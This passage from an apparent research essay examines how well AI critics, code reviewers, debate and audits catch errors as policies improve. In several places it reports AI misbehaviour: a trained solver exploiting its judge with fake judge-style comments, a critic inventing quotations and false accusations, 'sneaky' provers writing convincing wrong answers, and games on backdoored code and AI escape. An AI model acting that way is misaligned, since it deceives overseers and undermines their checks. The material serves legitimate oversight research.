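More reasoning can help too. The 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from a test in which it gave its verdict immediately. When Chen and colleagues let models reason first, the models chose their own wrong answers less often, and those trained to reason at length did so least often. Reasoning can help a model use knowledge it overlooked, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

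Running code should provide more independent evidence, because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But someone has to decide what to test, and a model that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Cuadron and Gupta let their reviewers write and run tests, and the reviewers did so in nearly every case. Yet the faulty program failed these tests and its correct counterpart passed them in only 2% to 13% of pairs. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the instructions alone, and a correct human-written program passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites.

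Checks that use outside information are more promising. Dong tested a program that traced every number in a scientific report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their sources, but none of the 25 in which someone had made the same false change to the report, the results file and the log. A model reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. The two checks compensated for each other's weaknesses because they looked for different things.

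*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a September 2026 experiment that compared two ways of making reviews more independent. Using separate sources of evidence made a difference of 40.9 percentage points, while using different models made a difference of 11.3. A second model that reads the same misleading document may well reach the same wrong conclusion.

Even one piece of outside information can help a model correct errors it did not notice. Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents a series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. Without feedback, the agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests at the next request, depending on the model. After a message saying only that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. The agents were therefore able to fix many of the errors. For the two models that received repeated messages, a single message naming the failing tests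 worked about as well as three messages saying only that something was wrong.

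## How useful is a critic once errors are rare?

When a policy improves, its critic has fewer errors to find but about as many correct outputs to flag by mistake. The critic's precision can therefore fall sharply even if the critic distinguishes errors from correct outputs as well as before.

Suppose a critic catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. The table shows what it would flag among 10,000 outputs. In the last row, its recall also falls to 40% because the remaining errors are subtler.

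| Outputs that are wrong | Error recall | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 40% | 40 | 495 | 7% |

A flag multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by the critic's error recall divided by its false alarm rate. With a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, that ratio is 16. If a fifth of outputs are wrong, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 16:4, or a probability of 80%. If one in a hundred is wrong, it raises them from 1:99 to 16:99, or 14%. To keep the probability at 80% when errors are that rare, the critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% without losing any recall.

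Two current critics, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, would mostly raise false alarms when errors are rare. If they performed as they did on Kong and colleagues' university-level proofs, but only 1% of the proofs were invalid, about 3% of GPT-5.5's rejections would be right, compared with 10% of Claude's. Claude misses more errors, but its rejections would be right more often because it rejects far fewer valid proofs.

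Low precision wastes a reviewer's time. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer in the table spends about 12 minutes per real error found when 20% of outputs are wrong. That rises to 72 minutes when 1% are wrong, and to more than two hours if recall also halves. In that last case, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 93% of the time.

Reviewers also misjudge flags. Suppose they accept one in ten false alarms and dismiss one in ten real errors. The share of accepted flags that are false alarms is then 3% when a fifth of outputs are wrong, but 41% when 1% are wrong. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in code review. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment as wrong and realizing only after an hour's work that it was right.

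Reviewers may also trust the critic too much when it flags nothing. With a 1% error rate, an unflagged output in the table has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, or 0.6% if the critic's recall has halved. Both figures are low mainly because the policy rarely makes errors, so a user would be unlikely to notice the drop in recall.

### When a comment is worth posting

OpenAI's code reviewer faces these problems on a large scale. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues describe a rule for deciding whether a comment is worth posting, which is that this quantity should be as high as possible:

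P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm does another half hour's worth of damage. If the bug would take ten hours to deal with later, the comment is worth posting when it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If the bug would take only one hour, the comment needs a 67% chance. A critic with 14% precision could therefore be useful for serious bugs, but not for minor ones.

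The rule also means a critic should comment less as the policy improves. The same suspicious line of code is less likely to be a bug if the policy rarely writes bugs, so more comments fall below the threshold. Some of the remaining errors will then go unreported because catching them isn't worth the false alarms.

OpenAI chose precision over recall for this reviewer, but developers can shift the balance by instructing it to report only problems that are both certain and critical, to report everything, or to do something in between. Even a correct comment can be worse than none, for example if it points out a typo in someone's private research notebook.

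Changing a critic's instructions mostly trades recall against precision, but giving it better information can improve both. Most earlier tools gave the critic only the changed lines and a little surrounding code. When OpenAI let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

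Dong showed how much the information given to a critic matters in a test on scientific code, where each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the critic flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. When the prompt named the step as the task, it flagged 73% and 36%. A flag doubled the odds of an error with the second prompt, but raised them by only about a quarter with the first.

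### Is OpenAI's oversight weakening?

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective, which suggested that oversight was "not being meaningfully weakened". They acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure this directly.

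The share of comments that authors act on is a rough measure of precision. It could be the same whether the reviewer found 90% of the bugs or 10%, so it can't show whether recall is falling.

The seven-point gap also doesn't show that the reviewer is worse at checking Codex's work. If authors act on every correct comment and ignore every wrong one, an equally good reviewer would produce this gap when the odds of an error are about a quarter lower in Codex's code. The gap could also arise because Codex's errors are harder to tell from correct code, or because people take less care over code they didn't write.

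In a separate experiment, OpenAI compared recall on human-written code and code written by Codex. The team took issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed, then tested how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of reasoning. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues. But it consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when it reasoned less. This is some evidence that Codex's errors take more effort to find.

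The test set probably overstates recall, because it contains only issues that a similar reviewer had already found. Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs and the earlier reviewer found 50. If the new reviewer finds 45 of those and 10 of the others, it scores 90% on the test, but its true recall is 55%. If Codex and both reviewers share blind spots, the bugs missing from the test set will be most common in Codex's code, and the test will not reveal this.

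Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix. This is closer to a count of escaped errors, but they gave no figures, and better code alone would have the same effect. Their evidence shows that the reviewer was still useful for checking Codex in late 2025, but not that oversight was as strong as before. The only recall figures suggest it was slightly weaker.

### What the 2026 figures measure

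More recent reports from companies have the same gap. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check one another's findings to remove false alarms. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore wrong comments without marking them, and the announcement gives no estimate of how many bugs the agents miss.

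GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot comments in 71% of reviews and leaves no comments in the rest, on the principle that "Silence is better than noise." GitHub tests the reviewer on known issues and tracks whether developers fix what it flags, but the post doesn't report the reviewer's recall either.

Even the share of comments that developers act on depends heavily on who measures it and how. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, published by Bugbot's maker, Cursor, Zhao had a language model judge whether developers had addressed each comment by the time they merged the change. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead counted comments that someone had marked as resolved on GitHub, in popular Python projects.

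| Reviewer | Addressed before merging (Zhao) | Marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78% | 67% |
| GitHub Copilot | 47% | 73% |
| OpenAI Codex | 45% | 55% |

Zhao treats comments that developers didn't address as false positives, but some of those comments are correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67, developers rejected the suggestion as incorrect, in 25 they postponed it, and in 114 they accepted it without marking the comment as resolved.

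Independent benchmarks do measure recall, and AI reviewers look much worse on them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects back to the changes that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those changes. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the bugs. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, even though 78% of its comments were useful, so a reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs.

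The AI reviewers in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) did slightly better, identifying about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. That test leaves out any issues the humans missed. Most of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* predate coding agents, so neither result shows how well AI reviewers check agents' work. Dong's test on short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closer. In that test, eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 30% of the faulty programs.

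Better figures for agent-written code matter because AI critics are often its only recorded reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found nearly 250,000 agent-written changes with an AI review. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. People may have checked some of these changes too.

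### How many errors it takes to measure recall

If a critic catches a share *r* of *n* known errors, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*).

If a critic catches 50% of errors, estimating that share (its recall) to within ten percentage points requires a sample of 96 errors, so about 100 is a reasonable minimum. Dong's 110 faulty programs, for example, give a range of 20% to 41% for the true recall.

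When 1% of outputs are wrong, finding 100 errors requires experts to check about 10,000 outputs. The mathematicians who annotated Hard2Verify took 90 minutes per solution. At that pace, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work. Measuring whether recall has changed between two policies requires even more checking, because estimating the difference with a ten-point margin of error takes about 200 errors from each policy. The experts will also miss some errors, and if the critic misses the same ones, its recall will look too high.

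Checking only a sample of the unflagged outputs saves limited work, because the sample must be large to estimate recall precisely. For the critic with 80% recall when 1% of outputs are wrong, experts could check all 575 flagged outputs and confirm 80 errors, which would measure precision well. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would then contain about two more errors. Finding two is compatible with anything from 2 to 68 missed errors overall, so recall could be anywhere between 54% and 97%.

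Using another model instead of experts brings back the base-rate problem. If 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors, a model that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs would report 288. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that this distortion grows with the ratio of the false alarm rate to the true error rate. A standard formula can correct the total, but only if the model's recall and false alarm rate are known, and its recall is just as hard to measure as the critic's.

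### Planted errors

Researchers can save effort by planting known errors in otherwise good outputs and counting how many the critic finds. They can then test the critic on 100 errors without searching 10,000 outputs for them. They can also estimate how many natural errors remain. If a critic finds 70 of 100 planted errors and 35 natural ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 50 natural errors, of which about 15 remain.

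That condition is hard to meet, because the person planting the errors largely decides how difficult the test is. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made 100 subtler errors, partly by deleting important information, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

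A critic's overall recall also depends on how common each type of error is. In one test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 22% of one type of planted error and 80% of another, so its overall recall could be almost anywhere between those figures. To estimate its recall on real errors, researchers would need to know how common each type is among them, including the ones nobody finds.

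Planted errors can be harder or easier to find than natural ones. In research on software testing, Andrews found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Faults made by small automatic changes to the code were similar to real ones. In the CriticGPT study, people also found planted bugs harder to spot than natural ones. But the critics tested by Mohsin and colleagues caught a larger share of planted errors than of real failed fixes. When the policy is strong, planted errors are probably too easy to find, because the policy's natural errors are the ones it failed to catch itself.

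Planted errors measure only a critic's recall, so researchers have to measure its precision separately. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both for an AI checker of published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted errors, and people confirmed 83% of the 316 possible errors it reported in 60 papers. But those papers had more than four confirmed errors each on average, and the checker's precision would be much lower if errors were rare.

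Measuring false alarms requires outputs without errors, which are also harder to prepare than one might expect. When Dong read the objections to supposedly clean reports and data, some described real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while preparing the test.

### Estimating the errors that two critics missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered errors from how much two critics' findings overlap. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

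Suppose two critics review the same outputs. The first finds 40 real errors, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second critic found 24 of the first critic's 40 errors, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all errors, its 30 must come from a total of 50:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The first critic's recall is then 80%. Together the two critics found 46 different errors, so we can estimate that about four remain without searching for them. A common version of this estimate for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives almost the same total here, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 55.

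The calculation assumes that the second critic is no more likely to find an error the first critic found than one it missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If there are 30 more errors that neither critic can detect, the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 80 and the first critic's recall is 50% instead of 80%. If the critics' findings were unrelated, they would have only 15 of the 80 errors in common. The actual overlap is larger because both critics find the same kinds of error, so it isn't evidence that few errors are left.

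The interval of 44 to 55 doesn't cover this problem, because it allows only for chance. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which used the method to count prediction markets flagged by two automated classifiers, also warns that such dependence makes the estimate too low. But if one critic specializes in arithmetic and the other in logic, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high.

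*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates with the known number of defects in software documents checked by human inspectors. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Four AI critics may not be enough, because their errors are so similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, fewer than one such item would be expected.

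The method should work better when the two checks work differently. In one of Dong's experiments, a program that tested data against its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and an AI reviewer flagged 65. Both flagged 45 of the same items, which gives an estimate of 133 faulty items, close to the true total. But that estimate implies that the two checks missed 21 faulty items, when they missed 28.

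Someone has to confirm each finding before counting it, because two critics will often raise different false alarms, which inflate the estimated number of errors. When errors are rare, most of the work will go into rejecting false alarms. Once those are removed, an estimate from similar critics is best read as a minimum number of errors, and the recall it implies as a maximum. If even that maximum falls from one policy to the next, the critic is probably catching a smaller share of the errors. If it stays steady, the number of errors that neither critic can find could still be growing.

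## What follows for oversight that relies on critique?

The argument for overseeing AI with critics rests on four premises:

1. People can judge a critique more easily than they can find the flaw themselves.
2. The critic finds the flaws that matter.
3. The critic reports them truthfully.
4. Training on the resulting judgements improves the policy, and doesn't merely leave it with the flaws the critic misses.

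Saunders and colleagues called a version of the first premise a key assumption of their approach. The second premise weakens as policies improve, because a given critic catches a smaller share of their errors. The third can fail when training rewards a critic only for its verdicts, which is why DeepSeek added a check for invented flaws. The fourth depends partly on updating the critic as the policy changes.

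Oversight that relies on critique needs both a critic that finds the errors and a person who judges its critiques correctly. In Kong and colleagues' 2026 test, GPT-5.5 correctly explained the error in 55% of the invalid proofs. A person who judged every critique perfectly but found no errors unaided would approve the other 45%. If that person also dismissed one in five correct critiques, they would approve 56% of the invalid proofs.

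### What people do with a critique

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of the raters also saw eight critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had planted to mislead readers. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

Raters could have got this result by believing everything the critic wrote, so the writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 71% of the flaws reported with the critic's help and 73% of those reported without it. Raters with critiques found more real flaws (0.96 per summary instead of 0.62) at almost the same precision, but they also reported more flaws that weren't real (roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2).

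Assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The 45% figure depends both on whether the critic mentioned the flaw and on whether the rater believed it, so it tests the first two premises together.

In the 2024 CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues gave programmers a review that CriticGPT had already filled in and let them edit it. The programmers often deleted comments but less often added any. Their reviews contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, but more than reviews by people working alone. They were more thorough than the unassisted reviews, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The programmers helped filter out false claims, though they missed some, and they did little to make up for problems the critic had overlooked.

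Both experiments suited the first premise well. A rater could check a claim about a summary against the original passage, and a programmer could run the code, which was usually short. Judging a claim is harder when the rater lacks the knowledge to check it.

### When the rater can't easily check

In an encouraging early result, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and proposed a less encouraging explanation for the factual questions, which is that people may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy works even if people can't spot the model's errors, and it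 stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people were unlikely to know the answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the right one 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

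Each of the 192 people had one question that GPT-3.5 initially answered wrong, and 72 of them still ended up with the right answer. For 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation. Forty of the 72, or about a fifth of all 192, had caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer from its replies. Looking for contradictions may work less well on newer models, because stronger models' errors tend to contain fewer of them.

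Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, so they saw a case against its preferred answer, much as they would with a critic. This didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy, but they were right more often on the questions the model got wrong.

The second experiment gave 106 people more time and access to the web. For each of 48 questions, they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and researched it for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list made no difference overall. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73%.

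People were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, after their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who found support for one claim in the answer may have taken it as support for the conclusion. Offering some participants a bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

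The lists were a weak substitute for critiques. They suggested what to check without identifying an error, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. The experiment shows that people can fail to notice a wrong answer even with time, money and guidance, but not that they would reject a specific, correct objection.

### Evidence from 2026

More recent experiments suggest that hearing an opposing argument helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy barely changed, from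 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the final accuracy was not impressive. Random guessing would score 50%, and with about 90 people in this condition, the margin of error is about ten points. Another important limitation is that one debater always defended the true statement, whereas a critic may not notice the error.

People who oversee coding agents can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign of failure. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misinterpreted evidence of the defect. A critic could help by telling people what to test, but some would still misinterpret the evidence.

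A shared critique may also make raters less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people rated a scientific paper with the help of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference reviews gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If the critique had missed a serious flaw, adding raters might not have helped find it.

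Experts seem better able to judge specific objections. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that researchers translated into a language a computer can check. The researchers reviewed the translations by hand, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes. The models found mistakes in 11 translations that the researchers had missed in their own review. Once the models pointed out these mistakes, the researchers could recognize and correct them, as the first premise predicts.

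Experts can also reject false objections. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two people with mathematical training reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. They rejected three in which the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive human one and flagged a missing case that the proposition didn't require.

Neither study compared experts working with a critic to experts working without one, and neither could count errors that both the experts and the AI missed. Controlled trials on hard tasks would need to measure the critic's effect and these shared misses separately. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, add that most oversight experiments record only the judge's verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw. The paper provides solutions with errors marked by experts so that researchers can test whether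 judges find them.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Human trials usually compare only one or two models, so they can't show how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this change by having language models of different strengths play games against each other. In each game, a guard tries to stop an opponent from evading oversight.

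They rated the players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time.

Each model gets one rating as a guard, one as an opponent, and a general rating based on how often people prefer its answers to other models' answers. Engels and colleagues describe how skill at a game changes with general ability. While models are too weak to play the game properly, small improvements in general ability don't raise their skill. Skill then rises steadily with general ability until the models play as well as possible.

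Oversight gets harder as both sides improve if the opponent's line is steeper than the guard's. The table shows the pattern in the four games and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the guard's.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
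| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but at this gap the judge's estimated accuracy is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### When oversight in stages helps

The success rates in the table allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

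Suppose general ability raises the guard's and the opponent's ratings equally, and a guard has a 300-point advantage over an opponent of the same general ability. The goal is to oversee a model whose general rating is 600 points higher. In a single step, the guard is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With three steps of 200 points each, every guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so all three succeed 26% of the time. Splitting the gap into four equal steps would lower the overall success rate to 24%.

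If the guard has no initial advantage and the target is 300 points stronger, one step again succeeds 15% of the time, but two steps of 150 points both succeed only 9% of the time. Staging therefore helps when the task favours the overseer, or when the overseer's skill rises faster with ability than the opponent's, but otherwise the extra steps add chances to fail.

Using each trusted model as a critic of its successor works only if catching errors is easier than getting them past the critic. The generation-verification gap is a reason to expect this, but it is less certain because critics catch a smaller share of the errors that stronger models make.

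### How far the games apply to critics

Backdoor Code is the game closest to critique, because the guard reads a program and looks for a flaw. Stronger opponents were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the guard. This differs from the evidence on ordinary mistakes, where stronger models' errors are harder to find.

The 10% estimate for this game also extends well beyond the observed results. Even the strongest opponents won only about half of their games against the weakest guards. The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue and that neither side reaches its upper plateau.

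The opponents were following instructions to deceive, while most errors in a policy's work are unintentional. A policy that makes unintentional errors may be easier to oversee than one that deceives deliberately, although training can make its remaining errors convincing. The games also don't measure error recall and false alarms separately. For critics, the main lesson is that the overseer's and the policy's abilities have separate effects, so researchers should measure both.

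In their paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues raise another objection to the results on debate. The questions didn't get harder as the judges improved, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments. Real policies take on harder tasks as they improve, so a judge may lose the advantage of knowing more answers.

### Weak models as judges

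*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, mostly with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question directly.

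In the version most relevant to critique, the stronger model chose its own answer. When it argued alone, the judge found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on such judgements could reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Stronger debaters also led to somewhat more accurate judgements, which suggests that a stronger critic can help a fixed judge.

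Carro and colleagues found that this help is unreliable with newer models. Reading debates by Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. A judge can evidently be too weak to benefit from a strong model's arguments.

Training also changes the arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems and to criticize its own solutions. A weaker, frozen model gave eight verdicts on whether each solution was correct. The solver earned a reward of *r*, the share of verdicts that favoured the solution, and the critic earned 1 − *r*.

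Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training with the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. These results support the fourth premise, since training with a critic prevented much of the loss in accuracy.

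They are less favourable to the third premise. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack them, because it earned nothing when the judge accepted a solution. In early tests without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although both sides still used aggressive language.

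A critic that has to persuade a judge therefore needs a penalty for false claims, or an opponent who can expose them. It must also know more than the judge. The 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues cites *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as evidence that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

### Tools and answers that are easier to check

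One way to improve oversight without using a larger critic is to give the critic tools, such as access to a whole codebase and the ability to run programs. This raised recall and reduced false alarms for OpenAI's code reviewer. It also makes reviews slower and more expensive, and requires a secure place to run untrusted code. The main limit is that the critic still has to choose the right test, which the models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment rarely did.

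Structured checks for research mathematics have also brought modest gains. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), an AI grader that followed a set evaluation procedure agreed with human graders on 63.3% of the code submitted as part of proofs, up from 54.2%.

Another option is to train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family on school-level maths problems. Each round had two steps:

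1. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

The sneaky solutions gave the verifier increasingly subtle errors to learn from, and it became harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier to check, and people with limited time judged them more accurately as training went on. By contrast, a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people found hard to evaluate.

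Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained only for correct answers solved more problems than one trained to be checkable. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and a developer competing on accuracy may not want to accept it.

The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. It is unclear how well the benefit carries over to tasks where nobody knows the answer, the ones that most need oversight. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions during training. Checkable answers help when a model is rewarded for correct solutions, but the same training can teach a model to write errors that people miss.

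### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a designer can replace much of the critic's work with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It catches subtle errors as reliably as obvious ones, so the check doesn't weaken as the policy gets stronger.

The main drawback is the work of translating the theorem and its proof into the proof assistant's language, but AI systems now do much of it. By October 2026, the best system had produced computer-checked proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset.

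The proof assistant can't check whether the translated statement means what the mathematicians intended. If the translation leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, the assistant may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The 11 faulty translations in that dataset show that such errors can remain even after human review. The dataset's paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 translated statements, had needed 511 corrections.

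A mathematical statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so it takes less work to check, but checking it still requires judgement, and a critic can help. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reviews the checks that people and programs had run on a set of OpenAI's results. It identifies no remaining confirmed major error in the main results, but warns that computer-checked versions establish only the statements as translated into formal language. People had not independently reconstructed every informal proof.

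Most tasks don't allow such a check. A program can prove that code sorts a list correctly because a designer can specify exactly what sorting means, but nobody can define a fair summary or a wise policy recommendation that precisely.

### Auditing a random sample

Expert audits work on any task that experts can judge. The designer draws a random sample of the outputs that the critic approved and has experts examine them without relying on the critic's report. The share of bad outputs in the sample is an estimate of the share among all approved outputs.

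Small samples give weak assurance. In *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open mathematical problems, experts accepted all 17 proofs that a verifier based on GPT-5.5 had approved. This is a good result, but if 16% of all approved proofs were wrong, a random sample of 17 would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time.

If experts find no errors in *n* randomly chosen outputs, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of approved outputs are wrong takes 299 checks with no errors. The Hard2Verify annotators needed 90 minutes per solution, so at that rate the checks would take about 450 hours, or 11 weeks of full-time work for one person.

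Measuring the critic's recall when errors are rare could take 10,000 checks. The audit takes far less work because it measures only escaped errors, so the designer has to repeat it when the policy or its tasks change.

Experts also disagree and make mistakes. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts reviewed the same 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science. Their average agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit will miss errors that both the experts and the critic overlook.

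Random audits are least useful for catching rare catastrophic errors. If one approved output in 1,000 contains such an error, a random sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of including one. A designer can audit high-stakes outputs more often, but only if someone can identify them in advance.
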